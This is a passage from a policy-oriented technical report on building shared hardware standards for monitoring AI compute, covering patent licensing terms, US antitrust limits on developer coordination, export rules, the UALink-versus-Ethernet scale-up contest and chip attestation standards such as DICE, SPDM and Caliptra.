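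Most bodies also ask for a promise about licensing. Reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms let a patent owner charge but require it to offer everyone a licence, while royalty-free terms require it to offer that licence at no charge. PCI-SIG and Ultra Ethernet's main technical groups use RAND. The Ultra Ethernet groups did not choose the Joint Development Foundation's royalty-free option, which applies to "necessary claims", meaning patent claims that a compliant product infringes and has no technically reasonable way to avoid. A participant may exclude a patent by giving written notice before final approval, while the others still have time to design around it.

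The weakness of reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms is that patent owners don't have to say in advance what "reasonable" means. Motorola once asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product that used its Wi-Fi and video patents. In 2013 a federal judge set the Wi-Fi royalty at about 3.5 cents per Xbox. On a $40,000 accelerator, 2.25% would be $900, so five patent owners charging that rate would collect a total of $4,500. On a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, they would collect $45 million, compared with $1,750 if each charged 3.5 cents per accelerator.

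Stricter patent rules can drive patent owners away. In 2015 IEEE discouraged owners from asking courts to ban products that used their patents, and recommended basing royalties on the smallest component that used the invention. Qualcomm and several other large owners refused to make licensing promises on those terms, and IEEE later relaxed them.

For the monitoring part of a standard, royalty-free terms look worth that risk. If a regulator made the report format compulsory, chipmakers couldn't refuse it, so the owner of a necessary patent would have more leverage than in an ordinary standard. A simple report format should also be easier to design around existing patents than a fast link. Neither policy binds a patent owner that never joined the standards body, because that owner has made no licensing promise.

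### What US antitrust law allows rivals to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing and bare limits on output as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They generally apply this rule to standards, because compatible products help buyers.

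Even so, companies have misused standards bodies. In 1980 producers of steel conduit for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its meeting, where a proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to that campaign. It had also held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in 1982, after volunteers on one of the society's committees used an official letter to cast doubt on a competitor's boiler safety device. A committee with a majority from one chipmaker could similarly harm a rival by declaring its counter inaccurate.

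Two later laws reduce the risk for different parties. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984 and took its present name in 1993, protects the companies in a joint venture. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the venture. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. For a loss of $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million rather than $300 million.

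In 2004 Congress extended both protections to standards development organisations. To qualify, a body needs open and balanced procedures, consensus decisions and an appeals process. The protections cover its work on testing products for compliance, which would help a certification programme. But the law explicitly excludes the companies that take part, so chipmakers writing a standard at IEEE would get no protection from IEEE's status. Members of a consortium could get some protection of their own by registering as a joint venture.

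Federal antitrust guidance on cooperation between competitors is thin. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia replied that they wanted case-by-case judgement and no exceptions for particular industries. For more certainty, a group of chipmakers could describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

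### Agreeing on a meter and agreeing on a limit

An agreement to perform fewer operations is legally much riskier than an agreement on how to count them, which leaves each developer free to perform as many as it likes. Limits have been under discussion since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on frontier developers to slow down together, possibly by limiting the computing used for training and the use of AI to improve AI. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver and notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

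In October 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight analysed agreements among AI developers to slow down collectively and concluded that a court could treat them as output restrictions. If the court decided that an agreement's sole purpose was to restrict production, the agreement would be illegal per se, and the firm thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to change that. Wording and structure would matter a great deal, and developers that invest jointly in safety research while each setting their own timetable are in a much better legal position than developers that promise to slow down together.

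Holland & Knight also finds that existing laws offer "only partial protection". One reason is that the 1993 act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. A promise to train smaller models is hard to fit into that exception.

Some antitrust lawyers are less pessimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law permits restrictions which support a legitimate joint project. It also cites John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers should have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI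 & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One suggested that a standards body might be enough under present law. Another warned that some industries had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but officials have shown little enthusiasm. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the combination of regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as offering to meet any laboratory with a concern. AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow development,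 Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

A monitoring standard carries much less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown, but the two are connected. Cartels tend to break down when members can cheat unnoticed, and a trustworthy count of every developer's computing would make cheating on a slowdown visible. If the same companies negotiated the meter and the slowdown in the same meetings, a plaintiff could argue that the meter was part of the slowdown agreement. Ultra Ethernet's charter shows how to keep them separate. It bars members from discussing prices, customers or the division of markets, and leaves each free to develop competing products and ignore the specification.

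The reports could also raise antitrust problems if they circulated among competitors. The Justice Department and several states sued Agri Stats, a consultancy that collected data on prices, output and costs from meat processors, sometimes weekly, and sent it back to them in reports. The enforcers did not need a signed price agreement to object. WilmerHale expects the proposed settlement to indicate how the agencies will treat such exchanges in future (*DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*, 2026). An auditor that sent every developer a weekly table of its rivals' computing would be uncomfortably close to that model. It would be safer to send each developer's figures only to the regulator, and to publish at most whether the developer had passed.

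The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on emission controls and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fine at about a billion dollars. A hardware standard should therefore set a minimum level of security and leave every chipmaker free to exceed it.

### Export rules and Chinese members

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since May 2019, so American companies need a licence to give it many kinds of technology. Some American engineers then became reluctant to speak in standards meetings that Huawei attended. In response, the Commerce Department issued a rule in 2020 that let them share certain technology for standards work without a licence, and widened it in 2022. The exemption covers less sensitive technology and some encryption, and applies only if the resulting standard is meant to be published.

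Chinese companies already belong to the American consortia. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei, Baidu and Tencent among Ultra Ethernet's members, and a UALink Consortium announcement of new board members quotes Alibaba Cloud. Under Ultra Ethernet's charter, each member is responsible for getting any export licence it needs.

For a monitoring standard, the exemption probably lets American and Chinese engineers agree on the layout of a report, including the fields for a chip's identity, operation count and signature. It would not let Nvidia show Huawei how to build a tamper-resistant counter into an advanced chip, because the technology for designing such chips needs its own licence. Ultra Ethernet's charter lets a working group restrict a finished specification to participants, and a group that did so might lose the exemption because of its condition about publishing. A standard meant for both countries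 would do better to specify what a counter must report and how testers check it, and leave each chipmaker to design its own circuit.

### How bodies divide the work

No existing body covers everything from the link between devices to the display an auditor reads, so standards bodies sign agreements to divide the work. Ultra Ethernet builds on Ethernet, which IEEE maintains, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2024) has announced a liaison with the IEEE group for wired Ethernet and an alliance with the Open Compute Project. UALink has a similar partnership with the Open Compute Project to bring its specification into open system designs, according to Converge Digest.

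The arrangement between UALink and DMTF is a useful model because its text is public. DMTF is an industry body that writes standards for managing computers remotely, including Redfish, which defines how software communicates with a server's management controller. In February 2026, the two bodies announced that they had agreed on a work register, a short document that divides the work between them. UALink defines the link, and DMTF extends Redfish so that the same management software can handle UALink devices.

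The register, which DMTF (2026) published, commits both bodies to "reasonable efforts" to avoid conflicting standards. UALink proposes changes to Redfish, members of both bodies review them, and DMTF publishes a draft for public comment before the final version. UALink can share confidential drafts in joint meetings. The paperwork took only a little longer than planned, with approval due in November 2025 and the two boards giving it on 18 December and 8 January. In April 2026 UALink released its first management specification, which a Google engineer quoted by the UALink Consortium described as "powered by gNMI and Redfish". (gNMI is a protocol for reading measurements from network equipment.)

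The register has a gap that a monitoring standard would have to close, because a body that contributes text to the other grants a permanent copyright licence but no patent licence. A chipmaker can copy the text into its manual and still infringe a patent by building what the text describes. If one body wrote the link, another the report format and a third the security requirements, the chipmaker would need suitable patent promises from the members of all three.

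The table below lists a suggested standards body for each part of a shared standard. These are judgements based on the rules and records above, and several parts could reasonably go to a different body.

| Part of the standard | Suitable forum | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plugs, cables and optical modules | Agreement among suppliers | Few companies need to agree, and speed matters most |
| Scale-up and scale-out links | UALink and Ultra Ethernet, with IEEE for basic Ethernet | The engineers and the patent promises are already there |
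| Names and formats for telemetry | DMTF, with royalty-free terms | Redfish already connects to management controllers |
| Monitoring device that attaches outside the chip | Open Compute Project | Outsiders can inspect the design as it develops |
| Cryptography and resistance to tampering | NIST, with public review | It has the expertise and an existing testing programme |
| Rules for counting operations | IEEE | Engineers from chipmakers, auditors and universities can all vote |
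| Acceptance by rival governments | ISO/IEC, adopting finished texts | Each country has a vote |
| Limits on how much computing developers may use | Governments | A limit agreed between rivals could be illegal per se |

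## Connecting accelerators from different makers: what UALink's record shows

Rival chipmakers have already tried to share the scale-up network, an important part of their products, and the result gives some idea of what they would accept in a monitoring standard. UALink's founders wanted any company's accelerators to work with any company's switches. By the end of 2026, most of them had also backed an Ethernet alternative, and the largest prospective maker of UALink switches had given up on making them.

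### What a scale-up link has to do

The weights of a large model often don't fit in one accelerator's memory, so engineers spread them over many, and each chip constantly needs data that another one holds. On a scale-up network, a chip fetches that data with a load instruction, the same kind it uses for its own memory. Its hardware sends the request as a message through a switch, and the other chip returns the data, typically 256 bytes at a time. A store instruction writes data to the other chip. Scale-out networks usually rely on software to set up each connection first. *Scale up fabrics* (2025), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, puts the resulting delay at tens of microseconds, compared with about one microsecond for a load.

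A program can crash if a memory read never returns, so the network must not lose messages. APNIC gives a typical error rate of one wrong bit in 10^15 after error correction, or one every 2.8 hours on a link of 100 gigabits per second. AMD's newest rack has a scale-up network of 260 terabytes per second, so at full load that rate would produce about two errors every second. Each link therefore has to detect damaged data and resend it. If the chips handle the resending, each one has to keep a copy of what it sent until the other end confirms receipt. The storage for these copies takes up chip area and grows in proportion to the delay, so an accelerator that sends 9.6 terabits per second needs 2.4 megabytes if confirmation takes two microseconds and half that if it takes one.

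Designers also have to trade delay against bandwidth. Every message carries addresses and error checks along with its data, so packing several transfers into one message saves bandwidth. In an Ethernet design that Broadcom published for scale-up networks, a single 256-byte transfer takes up 316 bytes on the cable, so 81% of the capacity carries data. Packing five transfers into one frame raises the share to about 91%. On a network of 260 terabytes per second, that increases useful data from 211 to 236 terabytes per second. But the first transfer has to wait for the other four, which takes about 10 nanoseconds on a busy port of 800 gigabits per second. If the port is running at a tenth of its capacity, the wait is about 100 nanoseconds, as long as a fast switch needs to forward a message.

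The switch itself involves a similar choice. Large buffers and flexible routing make it useful in more places but add delay and silicon. APNIC estimated the delays for three kinds of switch:

| Switch | Delay in the switch (nanoseconds) | Round trip for a load (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated UALink switch | 75 | 942 |
| Ethernet switch built for scale-up | 100 | 992 |
| Ethernet switch for both scale-up and scale-out | 200 | 1,192 |

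The rest of the round trip takes the same time because UALink uses Ethernet's signalling and cables. If a model needs 200 sequential exchanges per token, a 5,000-token reply requires a million round trips. These would take 0.94 seconds with UALink, 0.05 seconds more with an Ethernet switch built for scale-up, and 0.25 seconds more with a dual-purpose switch. Real systems hide some of this delay by computing while they wait. These figures are estimates from 2025, before anyone could buy a UALink switch.

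### Nvidia's link and its licensees

Nvidia has shipped NVLink since 2016. It designs the accelerators, the link and the switches itself, so it can change them together without waiting for a committee. An NVLink group usually has 72 accelerators, although Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* gives 576 as the maximum.

In May 2025 Nvidia opened part of this system to other companies under the name NVLink Fusion. Other companies can connect their general-purpose processors to Nvidia's GPUs, or their accelerators to Nvidia's NVLink switches. In either case Nvidia supplies part of the combined system and decides who gets a licence. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, lists agreements with Arm, AWS, Fujitsu, Intel, Marvell, MediaTek and SiFive. Intel co-founded UALink, and AWS has had a seat on its board.

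For a chipmaker without a link of its own, NVLink Fusion offers a proven network much sooner than a new standard could. It doesn't reduce lock-in much, since the customer still has to buy Nvidia's switches and accept whatever Nvidia changes in the next generation. A direct GPU competitor such as AMD would depend on its main rival for a critical part.

### UALink from 2024 to 2026

AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced UALink in May 2024 as an open alternative to NVLink. The consortium incorporated that October without Broadcom on its board. On 8 April 2025 the UALink Consortium (2025) announced version 1.0, which runs at 200 gigabits per second on each lane (one signal path in a cable) and connects up to 1,024 accelerators, the most that its 10-bit addresses allow.

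UALink 1.0 specifies four layers. The top layer defines requests to read and write memory, and the next packs them into 64-byte units. The third groups these units into 640-byte blocks, checks them and resends any that arrive damaged. The bottom layer, which puts the bits on the cable, is Ethernet's with small changes. Fixed-size units allow a simpler switch than Ethernet's variable-length frames. UALink's designers claim that up to 93% of the bandwidth carries data and that a round trip takes less than a microsecond.

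Turning the document into hardware took much longer. According to Tom's Hardware, building a ready-made UALink design into an accelerator typically takes 12 to 24 months, and APNIC expected the first switches 18 to 24 months after publication. Marvell, which designs chips for cloud companies, announced UALink products in June 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to buy XConn, which makes switch chips, for $540 million. RCR Wireless' *Marvell expands AI interconnect portfolio with $540m XConn deal* (2026) quotes Marvell describing a "rapidly emerging opportunity in UALink switching".

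The consortium published version 2.0 in April 2026, when nobody had yet shipped hardware for version 1.0. The main addition was in-network compute. Training a model involves adding up partial results held on many accelerators, and with this feature the switch adds them and returns the total, which cuts traffic. Nvidia's switches could already do this. According to ServerNews, the consortium's chair, Kurtis Bowman, who is also a director at AMD, said that chips for version 1.0 would reach laboratories in the second half of 2026 and go on sale in 2027. He acknowledged that UALink would not match Nvidia until version 3.0, about a year later.

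Before then, AMD had a rack to sell called Helios, which joins 72 accelerators. Its partners showed it at the Computex trade show in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) reports that the rack supports both native UALink and UALink over Ethernet, but that the first systems use Ethernet, probably because the UALink switches weren't ready. UALink over Ethernet sends UALink's memory requests inside Ethernet frames through Ethernet switches. Helios's specified bandwidth matches that of Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin rack.

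On 1 December 2026, Marvell CEO Matt Murphy told investors that leading customers had "decisively shifted towards Ethernet-based architectures" and that dedicated UALink switches no longer had a market. Marvell stopped developing them, moved the team to Ethernet switches, and said it would help customers who still wanted UALink's protocol by running it over Ethernet. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) concludes that Astera Labs will be the only prominent independent company still building dedicated UALink switches. Astera Labs' shares fell about 13% the next day, although *Astera Labs Aktie* (2026), a German investors' report, also points to share sales planned by trusts linked to the company's chairman.

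UALink's backers made their case before Marvell's announcement. In Converge Digest's *Q&A* (2026), Bowman argued that an Ethernet switch needs three to four times as much silicon as a dedicated switch and therefore uses more power. He expected several links to coexist at first, and customers to settle on one after comparing performance and total cost. He thought the outcome would become clearer within a year. He also pointed to UALink's more than 100 member companies. Astera Labs' Chris Petersen told Tom's Hardware that large cloud companies consistently asked for open standards with several suppliers.

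Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the argument about silicon. Bowman had a product to promote, and his figure may be right for a general-purpose Ethernet switch but too high for one stripped down for scale-up. Astera Labs (2026) began shipping a 320-lane switch in May that lets accelerators load and store directly, so there is demand for specialised scale-up switches of some kind. The company also sells to makers of PCI Express systems, so those shipments are weak evidence about UALink.

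### The Ethernet alternative

Ordinary Ethernet was a poor choice for scale-up networks. Its switches could discard data. To prevent this, a receiver usually sent a pause message when its buffer was filling up, but it still needed spare room for data already on its way.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification improves this with two additions. With link-level retry, the two ends of a cable resend damaged data between themselves without involving the accelerators. With credit-based flow control, the receiver tells the sender how much free space it has, and the sender never sends more than that. APNIC estimates that the older pause method needs twice as much buffering. Most of the specification concerns scale-out networks. Its transport method spreads the load across a large cluster by sending the packets of one message over many routes at once and letting them arrive in any order.

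In October 2025 the Open Compute Project formed Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), a group whose aims include low delay, flow control and reliable delivery. *Major network vendors team to advance Ethernet for scale up AI networking* (2025) names the twelve founding companies: AMD, Arista, Arm, Broadcom, Cisco, HPE Networking, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. ESUN does not prescribe how accelerators request access to each other's memory. Broadcom's scale-up design likewise lets a chipmaker put its existing private requests inside Ethernet frames. Slides by Broadcom (2026) list several competing methods that can run above ESUN's common headers, including Broadcom's, Meta's and UALink over Ethernet.

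So two makers' accelerators could use the same model of ESUN switch and still be unable to read each other's memory. Buyers may not mind much. They gain a good deal from a choice of switch suppliers, and probably much less from mixing rival accelerators in one rack, where software would have to divide a model between chips of different speeds.

In March 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI formed a second, narrower agreement, the Optical Compute Interconnect Multi-Source Agreement (OCI MSA), to define how scale-up links send light through fibre. It starts with four wavelengths of 50 gigabits per second each, or 200 in each direction, and the companies aim to reach 3.2 terabits per second per fibre later. NVLink and UALink could then use the same fibre and optical parts while remaining incompatible with each other. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers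 to define optical scale-up interconnect* expects the group to move faster than an ordinary consortium because it has few members and only one layer to define. It also notes that the equipment's buyers, rather than its sellers, are driving the work.

Huawei, by contrast, said in September 2025 that it would publish the specification of UnifiedBus 2.0, a single protocol for connecting processors, memory and accelerators. It planned a group of up to 8,192 Ascend accelerators for late 2026, eight times UALink's limit. Very large groups help Huawei make up for chips that are individually weaker than Nvidia's. Chinese suppliers can build compatible parts from a published specification, but Huawei controls the text, and US sanctions make it unlikely that American chipmakers will adopt it. A monitoring standard that works with only one type of link would therefore miss either most Chinese systems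 or most American ones.

### Why customers chose Ethernet

UALink's chips kept to an ordinary chip-design schedule but were late for a market in which Nvidia and AMD now replace their accelerators about once a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that integration takes 12 to 24 months. If companies started work when version 1.0 appeared in April 2025, they would finish between April 2026 and April 2027, which roughly fits Bowman's forecast of sales in 2027. Tom's Hardware expected Helios racks with native UALink to be on sale for less than a year before their successor arrived. ABI Research, an analyst firm, predicted that products for UALink version 2 would come in 2028 at the earliest, when NVLink would be in its seventh or eighth version.

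UALink lacked a switch. The UALink Consortium says Synopsys demonstrated a working UALink connection over more than two metres of copper cable in November 2025, so the signalling was ready well before any switch was. Broadcom had been selling an Ethernet switch for scale-up since 2025. The lack of UALink switches explains AMD's decision well, since Helios could use either network and only Ethernet had switches. Marvell's decision is harder to explain this way, because Marvell was building a UALink switch itself and had just paid for more engineers, but its customers chose Ethernet for accelerators that hadn't yet shipped.

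UALink's members had divided loyalties, though this may have been a symptom rather than a cause. Six of its eight founders also helped to found ESUN. The other two were Intel, which has since signed up for NVLink Fusion, and Google, which has its own network for TPUs, so all eight had an alternative. Joining a consortium costs very little compared with designing a switch, so companies that weren't sure which link would succeed could sensibly join several. For the same reason, Bowman's figure of 100 members was weak evidence of demand. A large customer's commitment to buy a set number of native switches by a set date would have been stronger evidence.

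Ethernet's larger supply base is the main explanation. A switch company can use one design team, one set of signalling circuits and much of the same optical equipment for both scale-up and scale-out networks, and a data-centre operator can buy from suppliers it has already tested. Murphy made a similar point when he told investors that "Ethernet always wins". Marvell has an interest in that claim because it sells Ethernet switches and expects revenue from Ethernet scale-up products as early as 2027. But it had also invested heavily in UALink, so it probably had good evidence from customers, whom it did not name, before it gave up the product.

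InfiniBand, a specialised network that Nvidia sells, is an earlier example. It once dominated AI clusters, but SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* reports that Nvidia's own Ethernet products outsold it by a large margin in the Blackwell generation. SemiAnalysis also says that standard Ethernet still performed much worse unless a company put considerable work into customising it.

The same caution applies to scale-up. APNIC points out that removing enough features from an Ethernet switch to make it fast turns it into another specialised product, which the operator can no longer use everywhere in the data centre. The supplier still saves on engineering and components, but the customer loses part of its saving. However, an open specification like native UALink only reduces lock-in if at least two companies make the product. With Marvell gone, a customer who chose native UALink to escape dependence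 on Nvidia could end up depending on Astera Labs for switches.

### Which layers the rivals shared

UALink's layers fared differently. AMD's racks still use its memory requests, and UALink used Ethernet's signalling from the beginning. Customers rejected the layer between these two, which needed its own switch. The table shows each layer's status at the end of 2026.

| Layer | What it covers | Position among chipmakers |
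|---|---|---|
| Light in the fibre | Wavelengths and speeds | AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia are writing one specification |
| Electrical signals on copper | How bits travel over short cables | UALink and Ethernet use the same signalling, while Nvidia specifies NVLink's |
| Frames and resending | How switches read addresses and recover damaged data | Most are moving to Ethernet, except for NVLink and any remaining native UALink |
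| Memory requests | How one accelerator reads another's memory | Separate versions from Nvidia, UALink, Broadcom, Meta and Huawei |

In October 2026 Marvell (2026) announced a retimer, a chip that cleans up a fading signal and sends it on. It works with Ethernet, UALink and ESUN. The companies agreed most readily where they buy from the same suppliers and where the feature doesn't lead customers to choose one accelerator over another. Each company kept its own memory requests because these are closely tied to its chip's internal design, and changing them would mean redesigning circuits that already work.

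This suggests that chipmakers would accept a common format for monitoring reports sent from the chip much more easily than a common circuit for counting operations inside it. They could also send the reports through data centres' existing connections. Reports that needed a new switch or cable would face the same delay as UALink's hardware.

Shared Ethernet frames could also let builders of the network taps described earlier design one device for several chipmakers' scale-up networks. The device could use the frame headers to record which accelerators exchanged data and how much. Private formats and encrypted links would still be obstacles. Broadcom's slides list several encryption methods for scale-up networks, some of them proprietary.

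## Proving which chip and which firmware is running

A monitoring report is useful only if the auditor knows which chip sent it and which firmware produced it. Attestation can establish both, and chipmakers already share standards for several of its steps. They have not settled who should check the results, or which parts of a machine the results should cover.

### One attestation, step by step

In the factory, each chip gets a secret that no other chip has. In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia develop together, the secret is a random 512-bit number that either the chip generates or a machine in the factory supplies. The factory then burns it into fuses, tiny links in the silicon that cannot be restored once blown. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware foundation that hosts the project, the fuses hold the secret in encrypted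 form. When the chip starts, dedicated hardware decrypts the secret, uses it and clears it at once, so the chip's software never has access to it.

The chip calculates a pair of keys from the secret. It keeps the private key and gives out the public key. It can sign a message with the private key by calculating a number, the signature, that anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if someone has changed the message or signed it with a different key. The chipmaker issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this chip.

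Each time the chip starts, the root of trust measures the firmware by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file. Caliptra's firmware hashes are 48 bytes long, however large the firmware is. Changing one character of the firmware produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The auditor sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing the challenge and its own measurements. Without the challenge, an operator could save a good report, alter the firmware and then send auditors the old report.

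To check the report, the auditor follows a chain of certificates. The chip's certificate confirms the key that signed the report, and the chipmaker's certificate confirms the chip's certificate. The chain ends at a root certificate, which the auditor must already have obtained from the chipmaker by a trustworthy route. The auditor also checks that the chipmaker has not withdrawn any certificate in the chain, for example because someone stole a key.

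The last step is to compare the measurements with the chipmaker's reference values. The altered firmware in the earlier example, which underreported operations, would have a different hash from the published version, so the comparison would fail. Whoever makes the comparison reports the result to the party that relies on it, such as a regulator or a customer's software.

Many chips also have secure boot, which refuses to start firmware that lacks the chipmaker's signature. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot is easier to protect than attestation. For secure boot, the chip only has to store the chipmaker's public key where nobody can overwrite it. Attestation requires the chip to keep a private key secret, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports.

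### What confidential computing contributes

Chipmakers brought attestation to accelerators largely for confidential computing, which lets a customer use a rented machine without trusting the company that runs it. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and stops other software, including the operator's, from reading or changing what is inside. For example, a hospital could send a cloud company encrypted patient records for a model to analyse. The hospital's software would request an attestation and release the decryption key only if the attestation passed verification.

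An AI job runs on the host processor as well as the accelerator, so the hospital needs both verified. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service verifies the host processor and Nvidia's independently verifies the GPU.

This market helps auditors because its customers, like them, distrust the operator. But the hospital needs to check only the machines that handle its records, while an auditor has to check every accelerator at a site, including those whose owner has switched confidential computing off. Nvidia is moving in that direction. In a conference talk, two of its engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described how attestation now extends to the company's Fleet Intelligence software and to "out-of-band" checks, which usually go through a server's management controller instead of the software running the job.

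### The standards for each step

Four organisations have together standardised most of this procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic protocols, is the only one that did not appear in the earlier examples. The table also includes Caliptra, which is a finished design, while the other entries are documents.

| Standard | Organisation | What it fixes | Version |
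|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Trusted Computing Group | How a chip derives keys and certificates from its secret and its firmware | Several documents, which products follow to different degrees |
| SPDM | DMTF | The messages that request a device's certificates and measurements | 1.4.0, May 2025 |
| TDISP | PCI-SIG | How a protected job on the host accepts an accelerator or other device | Part of PCI Express, first published in 2022 |
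| Attestation roles (RFC 9334) | IETF | Who produces, checks and relies on the evidence | 2023 |
| Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | IETF | A format for signed claims about a device | 2025 |
| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance | The root of trust's circuit and firmware | 2.1, October 2025 |

DICE makes a chip's keys depend on its firmware. At each stage of start-up, the chip combines the secret it holds with the hash of the next piece of firmware. It uses a function called HMAC, whose output nobody can predict without the secret. In simplified form:

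Stage 1 secret = HMAC(factory secret, hash of the first firmware)

Stage 2 secret = HMAC(stage 1 secret, hash of the main firmware)

Each stage makes a key pair from its own secret. It then signs a certificate for the next stage's key that includes the next firmware's hash, and passes on only the next stage's secret. Altered main firmware therefore receives a different key and a certificate containing the altered firmware's hash. It can't forge a certificate with the original hash, because it never gets the stage 1 key. Caliptra also mixes in the chip's security settings, so the certificate shows whether someone has turned on debugging, which can expose a chip's internal data.

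Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates for the ConnectX-8 network card. Three are part of the card's firmware image, and the factory installs the fourth. The card makes the last two each time it starts. One holds a hash of the hardware settings and the first firmware, and the other holds a hash of the main firmware. The last certificate's key signs the reports. But Nvidia followed a draft of the Trusted Computing Group's document and put these hashes in a field that the group's registry reserves for a different type of data. A verifier that followed the registry strictly could misread the hashes or reject the card. Companies may therefore need a conformance test even when they implement DICE in good faith.

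SPDM is the protocol the verifier and the device use to communicate. They first agree on a version and a set of algorithms, and then the verifier asks for the certificates, sends its challenge and requests the measurements. DMTF (2025) lists the standards bodies for PCI Express, the CXL memory link and NVM Express storage as partners, so the same messages can work for drives and memory devices as well as accelerators.

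Products lag well behind DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), which is at version 1.4.0. The international standard ISO/IEC 25706:2026, which DMTF announced, contains version 1.3.1, and Nvidia (2025) lists version 1.1 for collecting measurements from its network devices. The lag matters for long-lived equipment because version 1.4 supports signatures designed to resist quantum computers, a priority according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025). A monitoring standard would have to name a minimum version, and any minimum above 1.1 would exclude some equipment already in service.

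TDISP governs how a protected virtual machine on the host takes control of a device. The device locks its settings, and the virtual machine checks them along with the device's certificates and measurements. The virtual machine lets the device read its memory only after these checks. If someone changes the settings afterwards, the device enters an error state and must stop exposing the protected data. Nvidia supports TDISP on Blackwell. The H100 came too early to support it, so its confidential mode copies encrypted data through ordinary memory, which slows some jobs.

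The IETF mostly contributes vocabulary and formats. The chip is the attester, the party that checks its report is the verifier, and the party that acts on the verdict is the relying party. The IETF also describes two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the operator gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background check" model, the relying party receives the chip's report and sends it to a verifier of its own choice. The passport model suits a customer who only needs a yes-or-no answer. The background check is better for an auditor, who receives the original measurements and can reassess them later, for example after someone finds a flaw in a firmware version.

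### A root of trust that several chipmakers share

Caliptra is more than a document, because chipmakers put the same published circuit and firmware into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance kept Caliptra's scope small to make agreement easier and intends companies to use the design unmodified. The circuit takes up about 0.25 mm², or 0.03% of an H100's 814 mm², and it starts up and builds its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds.

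Anyone may contribute to Caliptra, but AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025). If each has one vote, no single founder can block a change. No auditor has a vote, but outsiders can inspect everything. Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) reports in *Caliptra 2.1* that the design undergoes independent security reviews under an Open Compute Project programme, and that outside firms check mathematically whether it has the properties it should. Version 2.1 mainly added protection for the keys of self-encrypting storage drives.

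Adoption is harder to judge. CHIPS Alliance names Google and Microsoft as committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its "server silicon products", which may not include its accelerators. It names no such commitment from Nvidia, although Nvidia was a founder. Dark Reading (2024) expected chips with Caliptra to start reaching the market in 2026. If every accelerator from Google and AMD had contained Caliptra in late 2025, it would have covered about 27% of the capacity that the five largest designers shipped that quarter. A standard that required Caliptra itself, rather than equivalent functions, would therefore depend on Nvidia adopting it.

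The shared Caliptra design also leaves physical protection of the circuit, factory integration and certification to each chipmaker. Two chips with identical Caliptra logic could therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

The factory is another weak point. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 alone could not stop someone on the production line from submitting their own key for the chipmaker to certify, which would give them a genuine certificate for a fake chip. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of certification requests, but the chipmaker must still make sure that nobody installs the same secret in several chips or copies the secrets on their way there.

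### From one chip to a package and a rack

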